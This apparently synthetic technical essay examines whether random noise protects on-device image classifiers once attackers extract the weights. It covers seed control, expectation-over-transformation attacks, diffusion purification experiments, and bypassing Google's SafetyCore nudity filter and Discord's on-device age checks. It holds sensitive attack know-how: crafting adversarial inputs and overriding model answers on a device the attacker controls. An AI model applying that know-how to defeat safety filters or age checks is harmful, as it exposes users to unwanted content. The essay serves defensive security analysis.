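# Who controls the randomness when a randomized model runs on an attacker's own device

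## What a randomized model is and what leaks with its weights

A randomized model is a machine-learning model whose answer depends on both the input and random numbers that the software draws each time the model runs. For example, a phone app that names whatever is in a photo might add a small random number to every pixel, then use a neural network to classify the noisy photo. If the app processes the same photo again, it adds different numbers. The answer usually stays the same, but on a hard photo it can change from "husky" to "wolf". The random numbers used in one run are called the draw.

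Developers add random noise to a model to defend against people who alter inputs to fool it. An attacker who cannot predict the noise has to find a change to their photo that works for most of the values the noise could take. But when the model runs on a phone, an attacker can often copy its learned parameters, called weights, off the device. How much the noise still protects the model then depends on what else the attacker copies.

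### Adversarial examples and the use of weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) define it for a photo x with true class y. An altered photo x′ is an adversarial example if it still belongs to class y, its distance from x is at most ε, and the classifier assigns it a different class.

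The choice of distance between two photos matters. It can be the number of altered pixels, the ordinary Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any single pixel. One noise-free defense in Sharad and colleagues' comparison reduces handwritten digits to pure black and white. It stopped every example from an attack that keeps the largest change small, but none from a related attack that keeps the number of changed pixels small.

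An attacker who has the weights can calculate x′ instead of searching for it. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The sign of each weight shows the attacker whether to brighten or darken that pixel. On a photo of 10,000 pixels, with weights of about 0.1 and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the total by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, and nobody looking at the photo would notice. In a deep network, the right direction for each pixel depends on the photo. The attacker can find it from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the score of the right class. Anyone with the weights and the network's structure can compute the gradient.

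Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, measured how much a model's own gradients help an attacker. They extracted 244 models from Android apps, all in TensorFlow Lite, a common phone format that offers no way to compute gradients. Their tool converted 92.6% of the models back into a form that does. Earlier attacks, which were developed on a similar public model (a surrogate) and then tried on the target, succeeded 10.23% of the time. Attacks using gradients from the actual model succeeded 89.03% of the time, with changes to the input a hundred times smaller.

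*SoK*, a critical survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), cites a count across three app stores in which between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection. Encrypting the file gives only limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model into memory before using it. Nayan and colleagues also reran published extraction tools and found many of them hard to reproduce or weaker on real models than advertised. Extraction therefore isn't certain to work, but someone deciding whether to ship a model should still plan for it, since a single success is enough to leak the weights.

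### Three ways to make the answer random

The simplest designs randomly change the input. Some add noise r to the input x and return f(x + r), where f is the ordinary network. Sharad and colleagues draw r separately for each pixel and color channel, uniformly between −δ and +δ, and clip the results to between 0 and 1. Other designs resize the photo to a random size or pad it with a random border of zeros.

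Sharad and colleagues tried plain noise with δ = 0.1 on MobileNet, a network designed for phones, using photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Nine attacks, all computed against the network without noise, cut its accuracy on altered photos to 2.78%. Adding the noise raised accuracy on the same photos to 67.82%, averaged over 200 runs, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from about 70% to 64%. The recovery depends on the attacker not knowing about the noise. When the researchers tuned the attack to the defense, it succeeded again, although it needed more steps and larger changes.

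Other designs randomize the network instead of the photo. The answer is f(x; w + r), with noise r on the weights w, or f_k(x), where the software picks network number k at random from a pool. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) lists more variants, including noise on the intermediate values between layers and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the network in each run. The paper's own method trains a network on a graphics chip at reduced voltage, so that hardware faults add randomness during training. The finished network is deterministic, so it is not a randomized model by the definition above.

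The remaining family takes a vote over many noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write the voted answer as

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + r) = c) is largest,

where r is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. Here P is a probability over all possible draws, so g itself contains no randomness: the weights and σ fix it completely. But no phone can compute P exactly for a neural network. It has to sample some copies and count, and the count varies a little from run to run. Voting also makes a certificate possible, meaning a proof that no change below a stated size alters g's answer.

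Voting takes more computing time than plain input noise, which needs only one run of the network per answer. Region-Based Classification, an earlier voting defense that Sharad and colleagues also examined, runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each photo. At ten milliseconds a run, one answer takes 100 seconds.

Voting over many noisy copies makes the more likely answer win more often than it would in a single noisy run, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker has altered a photo so that the network gets 40% of noisy copies right. A single noisy run is then right 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 copies is right only about 2% of the time. Sharad and colleagues left the vote out of their own test of Region-Based Classification because an attacker can aim to fool the majority.

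When a model answers from a single noisy run, the same altered photo can fool it under one random draw and fail under another. The sensible measure of success is therefore the share of draws on which the photo fools the model. For a deterministic model, that share is always 0 or 1.

Language models are also random when they sample the next word from a list of candidates. Whoever runs the weights sets the temperature (how far the sampling strays from the most likely word) and the random number generator's starting value.

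### Seeds and generators

Computers mostly get random-looking numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11. Real generators use vastly larger numbers, but the same generator with the same seed always gives the same draws on every machine. Engineers rely on this to reproduce bugs.

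All of a defense's unpredictability comes from the seed. In Sharad and colleagues' design, the software picks a fresh random key for every photo and uses it as the seed. The noise for pixel i is then G(key, nonce_i), where G is the generator and the nonce is a value that never repeats. They require a high-entropy key, one drawn from too many possibilities to guess. If a developer writes a constant seed into the app, the phone's owner still sees noise on the photo, but every phone adds the same noise in the same order.

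### What an extracted copy contains

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems on phones, describes the model file as holding the structure, the weights and the operations to perform, while code elsewhere in the app first resizes and normalizes the photo. A developer who adds noise has to put it in one of these two places, and both are on the device. The survey reports that researchers have already rebuilt such photo-handling code from Android apps, so it would be rash to assume that the noise code will stay private when the weights do not.

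The copy therefore includes the rule for the noise and its settings (δ or σ, the number of votes, the choice of generator). If the defense picks from a pool of networks, the phone has to store all of them, so the attacker gets them all. In Sharad and colleagues' terms, the attacker has moved from graybox (knows the network, unaware of the defense) to whitebox (knows everything about both). The same move undid the MobileNet result above.

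An attacker who has extracted the model's files still can't predict the next random draw on someone else's device if that device picks a fresh, unpredictable seed for each photo. But the attacker does know the distribution, meaning how likely every possible draw is, and can sample from it on their own hardware. That is enough to average over the noise and build an input that works across many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Faults That Fortify* names EOT as a known limit of randomized defenses, since averaging recovers usable gradients. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of defenses for image models, likewise rates random input changes as effective against weak attacks and less so against sophisticated ones.

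### What the on-device literature covers

Almost none of this work was done with phones in mind. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews research from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defenses for models that run on users' devices. It reports a total of 71 peer-reviewed works, but its selection table counts 61, with 17 on attacks and 44 on defenses. Adding the ten earlier surveys it discusses separately gives 71. Six of the 17 attack papers are about adversarial attacks. Of the 44 defense papers, 27 deal with theft of the model as intellectual property, and the review matches none of the 44 to adversarial attacks.

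The one-third figure and the zero on the defense side both depend on the reviewers' decision to sort each paper by its main technique. Zhou and colleagues' gradient work counts as intellectual property theft even though its purpose was better adversarial examples, so a third is an undercount if papers are sorted by purpose. On the defense side, Huang and colleagues list three tools as defenses against adversarial attacks, while Tsiatsikas and colleagues classify the same tools as protection against theft and reverse engineering. These tools disguise a model's structure and weights. They slow an attacker down but cannot make the weights useless, because the disguised model must still compute the right answer on the phone.

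Neither review lists a defense that randomizes a model's answers to resist adversarial examples. This is partly because Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched one database for phrases such as "on-device inference" and "mobile AI". That search would have missed a paper like Sharad and colleagues', which has no such phrase in its title, abstract or keywords. The experiments also have a gap, because Sharad and colleagues ran their noise on a machine with a 3.5 GHz processor and 32 GB of memory, and their accuracy figures don't measure delay or battery drain on a phone.

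## Sorting attackers by who runs the model and who draws the noise

Two attackers with the same extracted weights can pose very different threats to a randomized model. To tell these threats apart, someone deciding whether to ship the model should record, for each way people will use it, whose hardware runs the model, who draws the noise, whose decision the attacker wants to change, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

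### One image filter and two attackers

SafetyCore is an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity and to show a warning. According to Google's help page, all detection happens on the phone, and no pictures or results go to Google's servers. The model therefore has to be on the phone.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) of Skyld AI report that they extracted the model and used their copy to alter three harmless pictures, with changes meant to be too small to notice. When they sent the pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three. The same method should also let an explicit picture through unblurred, but the researchers chose not to show that for ethical reasons. Because all Android devices share one model, they conclude that an attacker can bypass the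 filter completely, whatever the picture. Three harmless pictures altered to trigger blurring are thin evidence for such a wide claim, and the researchers also note that altered pictures may stop working when the model changes. The result does establish that an attacker can prepare a picture on a private copy of the model and have it work in the real app.

A stranger who sends pictures to someone else's phone might use that copy to get an explicit picture shown unblurred, or a harmless one hidden behind a nudity warning.

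The other is the phone's owner, who wants a different answer on their own screen. Most owners have no need to fool the model. According to Google's page, the filter is off by default for adults, and teenagers without parental supervision can turn it off in their settings. Only supervised users can't, because their parents control it through a separate app. Even they may gain little from fooling the model, since the page describes a "Yes, view" button behind the warning and mentions no exception for supervised accounts. Owners would gain more if another app used SafetyCore to block pictures outright.

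Guyomard and colleagues describe no random noise in SafetyCore. Suppose Google added some to every picture before classifying it. The stranger would know from the extracted copy how the noise is distributed, but the recipient's phone would draw it only after the picture arrived. An owner with full control of the phone's software could read the noise or set it themselves. On a locked phone that runs only approved apps, the owner could do neither and would have no advantage over the stranger.

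### The four cases

An own-device attacker runs the model on hardware they control and wants to change its answer there. A remote-target attacker tests the attack on their own copy, then tries to fool a model running on a victim's device or a server. Own-device attacks split into two cases depending on who acts on the answer, and remote-target attacks split into two depending on who runs the target.

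| Case | Whose hardware runs the model | Who draws the noise | Whose decision the attacker wants to change | Attempts at the real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants a different answer on their own device | The attacker's | Software under the attacker's control | The app's, on the attacker's own screen | Unlimited |
| A distant party relies on an answer from the attacker's device | The attacker's | Software under the attacker's control | The distant party's | Unlimited on the device, but the distant party can limit submissions |
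| The target is a victim's device | The victim's | The victim's device | The app's, on the victim's screen | One per message, until the victim blocks the sender |
| The target is a server | The operator's | The server | The operator's | As many as the operator allows |

The last column leaves out rehearsals, because anyone with extracted weights can rehearse on their own copy as often as they like. Attempts at the real target matter because sending the same input repeatedly favors the attacker when the noise changes each time, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues show in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023).

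Age checks are an example of a distant party relying on an answer from someone else's device. Discord, a chat service, lets users confirm their age with a video selfie to access adult spaces. Software on the user's device estimates their age, the selfie never leaves the device, and Discord receives only an age signal. Discord also warns that it may limit how often a user can retry a method. In February 2026 it required its partners to run facial age estimation entirely on the device. According to EFF (2026), a digital rights group, Discord said that one early partner, Persona, "did not meet that bar." Keeping the selfie on the device protects the user's privacy, but it also means the check runs on hardware owned by the person being checked.

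How much that matters depends on the device. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) finds that many age checks are hard to get around only because most phones are closed systems. On an open system, users can install any software, so they can bypass the camera and send a forged video, or ignore the check. The paper describes this as a larger problem on desktop computers than on phones. If an age check used a randomized model, a closed phone would help keep the noise out of the user's reach, but an open computer would not. A developer who ships the same check on both should fill in the table once for each.

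### Five levels of power over the noise

Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the noise, or do to it. From weakest to strongest, an attacker may be someone who:

1. **Knows only the distribution.** The attacker has the extracted files, but the target uses a fresh, unpredictable seed.
2. **Has seen past draws.** The attacker also knows the noise that the target added to earlier inputs, perhaps because the app writes it to a log.
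3. **Knows the next draw.** The attacker can work out the noise before choosing an input, as when a developer writes a constant seed into the app.
4. **Chooses the draw.** The attacker sets the seed or the noise itself.
5. **Removes the noise.** The attacker edits the software so that the network runs without noise.

A known-draw attacker knows or chooses the next draw. Someone who can delete the noise code can normally rewrite it too, so removing the noise takes at least as much access as choosing it. Removing the noise doesn't always work better, because a network might label an altered photo correctly without noise but incorrectly under one particular draw. An attacker who can do both can use whichever works.

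An attacker whose target runs remotely normally knows only the distribution of the noise, and can learn the next draw only if the target's seed is predictable. An attacker who runs the model on their own device and fully controls the software has all five options.

### Why it matters who moves first

Most of a randomized model's protection depends on the attacker choosing an input before the software draws the noise. Let x′ be any permitted altered version of a photo x, and let r be a draw. Write W(x′, r) = 1 if the model gets x′ wrong under the draw r, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can't see the draw has to pick one x′ and accept its average over all draws. An attacker who sees the draw first can pick a different x′ for each one. Their best expected success rates are related by

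max_x′ E_r[W(x′, r)] ≤ E_r[max_x′ W(x′, r)],

where E_r is the average over draws. The proof takes two steps. For any single draw, no fixed x′ can do better than the best x′ for that draw. Averaging over all draws keeps the inequality, and since it holds for every fixed x′, it also holds for the best one. Seeing the draw first therefore never hurts the attacker.

An attacker who sees the random draw before choosing how to change the input can succeed much more often than one who doesn't. Suppose an app flips a fair coin for each photo and uses network 1 on heads and network 2 on tails. Small change A fools only network 1, small change B fools only network 2, and no permitted change fools both. An attacker who must choose before the flip succeeds 50% of the time with either change, while one who sees the result first can use A on heads and B on tails and succeed 100% of the time.

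If a third permitted change, C, fools both networks, the attacker can send C and succeed 100% of the time, regardless of the coin flip and without seeing anything.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) works out how often choosing between two networks by coin flip helps against an attacker. Every photo falls into one of five groups, according to which networks the attacker can fool and whether a single change fools both. The table below uses made-up numbers to show how many of 1,000 photos the attacker can expect to succeed on.

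| Group | Photos | Coin unseen | Coin known | Coin chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks can be fooled, but only by different changes | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| One change fools both networks | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Only network 1 can be fooled | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Only network 2 can be fooled | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Neither can be fooled | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 600 |

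The attacker could fool the app on 560 photos if it used network 1 alone and on 540 if it used network 2 alone. Picking the network with a coin flip the attacker can't see cuts that to 450. If the attacker knows the result of the flip, the total is 550, the average of the two networks. Against this attacker the total is always that average, so the pair can never beat the better network alone. An attacker who chooses the result succeeds on 600 photos, more than with either network alone. A developer who expects attackers to know the result would do better to ship network 2 alone.

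The difference between an unseen coin and a known one comes entirely from the 200 photos where it takes different changes to fool the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the coin beats the better network only if the share of such photos is larger than the difference between the two networks' own failure rates. Here the share is 20%, well above the 2-point difference. But in practice a large share is very difficult to achieve, because a change that fools one network often fools another too. If one change fooled both networks on 180 of those 200 photos, an attacker who couldn't see the coin would succeed on 540 photos, the same number as against network 2 alone.

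The theorem also implies that choosing randomly between two networks can at most halve the failure rate of the weaker one, and here the number of misclassified photos could never drop below 280.

Voting over several draws can narrow the gap in robustness between a draw the attacker can't see and one the attacker knows. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyzes a classifier that fixes a set of draws in advance and always returns their majority answer. This classifier is deterministic, so an attacker with the files knows every draw. With high probability over the choice of draws, it is still nearly as robust as the randomized version, and the number of draws it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. Roughly, if every permitted change fools clearly fewer than half of all possible draws, then a large enough fixed set is unlikely to contain a majority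 that any one change fools. Voting can't help in the coin example, because the best change already fools half the draws.

### What game theory assumes the attacker knows

Game theorists have argued for randomized classifiers on similar grounds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker and a defender with different goals and finds that both have an incentive to be unpredictable. In that model, the defender's best strategy is to choose at random among classifiers with different thresholds.

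*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that its game between an attacker and a classifier has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed choices that neither side would want to change. The coin example shows how this can happen. If the app always uses network 1, the attacker sends A. The developer would then rather use network 2, so the attacker switches to B, and so on. The paper also proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better in the worst case.

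*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that that proof assumes an attacker who doesn't randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomize and shows that the game has no duality gap, meaning its value is the same whichever side reveals its probabilities first. In the coin example, the developer can announce a 50/50 choice between networks and the attacker a 50/50 choice between A and B, and the attacker still succeeds half the time.

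But revealing probabilities is different from revealing a draw. A rock-paper-scissors player loses nothing by announcing that they will pick each move at random with equal probability, but if they show their hand before the other player moves, the other player can win every round. Extracted weights give the attacker the developer's probabilities. These theorems already assume the attacker has those, so they still apply as long as the attacker can't see the draw.

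The theorems no longer apply on a device the attacker controls, because the attacker can tamper with the choice of network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), an earlier paper on the same kind of defense, assumes that the software picks a network independently of the input. It calls this assumption crucial because no adversary can tamper with the choice.

Even where the theorems apply, they only show that a better randomized classifier exists, and building one has been harder. The defense in *Randomization matters* used one network 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and two research groups independently broke it. Dbouk and Shanbhag's analysis explains part of the failure. The attacker's success rate changes linearly as the probability of using the first network rises from 0 to 50%, and linearly again as it rises from 50% to 100%. The success rate is therefore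 lowest when the defender always uses one network or uses each half the time, and a 90/10 mix can at best tie with one of these options.

### What past draws give away

Researchers have studied for decades what an adversary can do against an online algorithm after seeing its earlier random choices. An online algorithm has to respond to each request before it knows the next one. The standard example is deciding which page of data to drop when a computer's cache, which holds K pages, is full. An adversary can keep requesting the page that a deterministic algorithm has just dropped, so that every request is a miss, meaning the page isn't in the cache. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than K times as many misses as the best choices made in hindsight.

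Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, compare three adversaries:

- The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but has to write down every request in advance. Randomization helps a lot here, cutting the best ratio for the cache from K to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For K = 100, that is about 5.2 instead of 100.
- The adaptive online adversary sees the algorithm's earlier answers before making each request, but has to serve its own requests as it goes, for comparison.
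- The adaptive offline adversary also sees earlier answers but serves its own requests at the end, with hindsight. Against this adversary, the authors prove, randomization adds no power at all.

The oblivious adversary corresponds to an attacker who knows only the distribution of the noise. For the other two, Albers writes in *Online algorithms* that the crucial question is whether the adversary may see the outcomes of earlier random choices. None of the three adversaries sees a draw before the algorithm uses it.

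A randomized classifier can still be useful against an attacker who has seen past draws. If an app draws fresh, independent noise for every photo, knowing the noise on yesterday's photo doesn't help with today's unless the attacker can use it to predict the generator. A cache is different because its contents carry over from one request to the next, so an attacker can use earlier answers to learn what it holds now. Similarly, if the software draws its noise once, at installation, and keeps it, an attacker who has seen that noise knows what the software will use next.

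A closer match comes from research on data streams, where an algorithm summarizes a long sequence of items with very little memory. In *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm has no secret key, and the adversary sees its entire internal state and every random number it has used so far. In each round, the adversary picks the next item, the algorithm draws fresh random bits and responds, and the adversary then sees those bits.

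Randomness still helps in this setting. To find every item that makes up more than a share ε of the stream, the best-known deterministic method needs memory that grows with (1/ε) × log m, where m is the length of the stream. Ajtai and colleagues' randomized algorithm replaces the (1/ε) × log m term with log log m. For a stream of a trillion items, log m is about 40 and log log m is about 5. But Ajtai and colleagues also prove that for some other statistics, such as certain measures of how unevenly the items are spread, even a rough estimate needs memory proportional to the number of possible items if the adversary has unlimited computing power.

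*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) connects this work to white-box attacks on machine-learning models. In Ajtai and colleagues' model, a white-box attacker also sees past random numbers, unlike in machine learning. The attacker doesn't see the next draw in either field, so a buyer can't tell from a claim of white-box robustness how a randomized model would fare on an attacker's own device.

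Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The formula behind a published result is a better guide than its label to whether the attacker sees the noise draw before choosing how to change the input. Dbouk and Shanbhag average over draws first and then take the maximum over changes, so their attacker must choose a change before the draw. In a paper that takes the maximum separately for each draw and then averages, the attacker has seen the draw.

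## When the attacker runs the model on their own device

On a phone or computer that the attacker fully controls, adding noise to a model gives almost no protection, because the noise is one step in a program that the attacker can change. For example, an app might estimate a person's age from a selfie before it opens an adult section. The app picks a seed, generates noise from it, adds the noise to the selfie, runs the network and opens the section if the output is "adult". The phone's owner can fix the seed or skip the noise, but they can also make the app open the section regardless of the network's output.

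Replacing the model's answer is usually the attacker's easiest option. It requires no gradients, altered selfie or knowledge of the network, and it would work just as well against a network that nobody could fool. A model's robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure protection against this attack.

Owners who can't edit the app may still be able to run it repeatedly. If fresh noise makes the network misjudge a particular selfie 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 runs is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

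An attacker who can't change the app may still know its noise, for example because the developer hard-coded the random seed. This attacker can't replace the model's answer, so they still need an adversarial example, but they can build it for one known draw of the noise instead of averaging over many. Researchers have measured how much this helps, mainly on a defense called diffusion-based purification.

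### How purification uses random numbers

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean up photos before an ordinary network classifies them. Their defense, DiffPure, first mixes the photo x′ with noise:

x_t = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · e,

where e is Gaussian noise and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the photo remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. The idea is that the noise drowns out the attacker's small changes and the model rebuilds a clean photo from what is left. Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much erases the object in the photo.

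The denoising is also random, because the software adds a little fresh noise at each step. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, the usual setting is 100 steps. Each photo consists of 3,072 numbers, so a single answer uses roughly 300,000 random numbers.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the noise

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave attackers different parts of this noise. Without purification, their classifier got 95.12% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos right, but 0% once an attacker could change each color value by up to 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. With purification, it got 85.94% of unaltered photos right. The attackers had all the weights and improved each altered photo in 20 small steps along the gradient. Those who didn't know the noise averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at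 every step.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Only the noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Only the noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Telling the attacker the starting noise lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points, and telling them the denoising noise lowered it by 12. Telling them both lowered it by 30, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. As long as part of the noise stayed hidden, the attacker couldn't fully predict the classifier's input.

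Liu and colleagues checked this with a second purifier that adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically. An attacker who knew the starting noise removed almost all of that purifier's robustness. Robustness therefore depends on whether any noise remains unknown to the attacker, not on where in the process the software adds it.

The attackers in this experiment knew the random draw but couldn't choose it. A device owner who can try several draws and keep the best result does at least as well, so robust accuracy against that owner would be 16.80% or lower. An owner who deletes the purification step only has to attack the plain classifier, which has 0% robust accuracy.

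Knowing the noise also reduces the computation an attack needs. An attacker who averages over 10 draws does about ten times as much work per step as one who needs a single draw. Liu and colleagues' attack on 1,024 larger photos from ImageNet, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, took about 7 days on eight high-end graphics cards.

Liu and Wei (2025) ran a similar test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They set the seed separately for every noising and denoising step, so that the attack and the final test used the same noise. Robust accuracy was 59.3% when the attacker did not know the noise and averaged over 15 draws, and 23.7% when the noise was fixed. On 200 ImageNet photos, it fell from 59.0% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attack used an approximate gradient that bypasses the purifier, because exact gradients would have taken too long. An exact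 attack might push both ImageNet figures lower.

An attack is much less effective when it is built for the wrong random draw. When Liu and Wei built an attack for one seed and tested it under another, the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%, not far below its 86% accuracy on unaltered photos.

Liu and Wei estimate that the noise affects the purified photo about 170 times more than an attacker's small changes to the input do. In practice, each draw of the noise produces a different classifier with its own weak spots. The best change against one draw had a correlation of only 0.08 with the best change against another. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best change against a given draw to 0.17.

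Liu and Wei explain the consequences with a simple geometric model. Near a given photo, the classifier has a weak direction, and a change to the photo fools it only if the change's component in that direction exceeds a threshold γ. A change of size ε that has correlation ρ with the weak direction has a component of ρε. If γ is 0.5ε, a change with correlation 0.17 fails, while a change built for the right draw of the noise has a component of the full ε and succeeds. They tested the geometric model on a classifier without noise by gradually turning random changes toward the weak direction, and accuracy dropped sharply partway through, as predicted. But none of their attacks on unknown noise had a correlation much above 0.2, so the geometric model's prediction for better averaging attacks remains untested.

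### An earlier experiment that found a smaller loss

Lucas and colleagues had fixed DiffPure's seed in 2023 and found a much smaller loss. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with a single seed, and 83% with two alternating seeds. With three, it matched the original. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising model, while Liu and colleagues concluded that it comes mainly from the noise.

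| Experiment | Noise unknown | Noise fixed | Share of robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.27% | 16.80% | 36% |
| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 23.7% | 40% |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet | 59.0% | 29.5% | 50% |

Lucas and colleagues may not have fixed all of the noise. They write that DiffPure's only random component is the noise it adds at the start, and that they reset the seed for that noise. But the equations in Nie and colleagues also include random noise in the denoising stage. If both kinds of noise came from the same generator, resetting it before each prediction would have fixed both. Machine-learning software often uses several generators, though, and resetting one doesn't necessarily reset the others.

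Based on the results of Liu and colleagues, robust accuracy should have dropped by about 2 points if only the starting noise had been fixed, but Lucas and colleagues saw a drop of 21. If all the noise had been fixed, it should have ended up near 20%, but it was 67%. So leftover random noise alone can't account for the difference.

A weak attack probably accounts for much of the rest. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, which saves memory by approximating the gradient with the adjoint method. According to *ADBM* (2024), later work found this a flawed way to attack the defense. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the purifier. Liu and Wei cite that paper's estimate of 46.84% for DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues originally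 reported.

The 88% also suggests the attack was weak. DiffPure got 89.26% of unaltered photos right in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the attack on the randomized version seems to have had almost no effect. An attack with poor gradients would miss many weak spots even with the noise fixed, which would explain why 67% of photos survived.

The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Wei fixed every noise term and used exact gradients on CIFAR-10, so their 23.7% is a better guide than 67% to what an attacker who knows all the noise can do. Tests with known noise are also easier to get right, because the model gives the same answer every time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that when the noise is unknown, checking many candidate attacks against too few noise samples can distort the estimated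 success rate.

The 83% for two alternating seeds isn't a good reason to ship two seeds, because Lucas and colleagues used a standard attack that doesn't exploit the order of the seeds. An attacker who has read both seeds in the app's files can work out which comes next and attack that one.

Lucas and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, where fixing the noise made almost no difference once the model voted over about five noisy copies. This is consistent with the theoretical result in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* for votes over a fixed set of draws. They also found almost no difference for a defense that adds noise and then refines the photo with an energy-based model, another type of generative model. But they again treated the refinement as deterministic, while the MEFA paper describes this kind of refinement as random throughout, so the doubt about their DiffPure result may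 apply here too.

### The protection that survives a known draw

Purification still helps when the attacker knows all the noise, because it shrinks differences between nearby photos. Liu and Wei found that, with the noise fixed, altered versions of a photo that started about 1.0 away from their common center ended up about 0.24 away. The change that reaches the classifier is therefore about a quarter as large as the one the attacker made.

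More purification increases this protection. When the attacker knew all the noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.6% with 50 denoising steps, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150. The extra steps take time, and too much purification also lowers accuracy on unaltered photos.

Dropping the starting noise also helped. A purifier that only denoises reached 34.9% with 100 steps, compared with 23.7% for the standard version, and got slightly more unaltered photos right (87.2% against 85.5%). If attackers are likely to learn the noise, this version is the better choice for the developer, even though it uses less randomness.

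Training can strengthen the purifier too. Liu and colleagues trained theirs further on noise they had shaped to mislead a classifier. Robust accuracy rose from 47.27% to 51.46% against attackers who didn't know the noise, and also rose against attackers who knew all of it.

Simpler defenses can outperform DiffPure when the attacker knows the noise. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, by up to 5.44 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But DiffPure loses 30 points or more when the attacker learns the noise, which is more than its lead. An adversarially trained network normally runs without noise, so its robust accuracy stays the same.

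### When a distant party relies on the answer

Sometimes the owner has to convince a service, such as Discord, that they are an adult. The service receives only the age signal that the phone sends, so an owner who controls the phone can send "adult" without running the model.

Hiding the noise from the device's owner is useful only if the service also stops the owner from replacing the model's answer. Even then, the gain is limited. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, hiding all the noise raised robust accuracy from 16.80% to 47.27%, but a stronger averaging attack lowered it to 41.02%. An age check with similar results would still be wrong on more than half of the altered selfies, including a few it would get wrong without any attack.

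A service can try to keep the device's owner from controlling the noise by using protected hardware, random values from its own server or physical noise in the chip. With any of these, an attacker who has extracted the weights can still practice the attack on another machine.

### Protected hardware

Many processors have a protected region whose memory the rest of the system can't read, even if the owner controls the operating system. A service can require the model to run there and ask for proof, a process called remote attestation:

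1. The service sends the phone a fresh random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old reply.
2. The protected region loads the model's code, and the chip computes a fingerprint of that code.
3. The region draws the noise, runs the model and produces an answer.
4. The chip signs the answer, the fingerprint and the service's number with a key that never leaves it.
5. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version it approved.

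This protects the noise, the code and the answer. If the owner edits the app to skip the noise, the fingerprint changes, and they can't sign an answer they made up.

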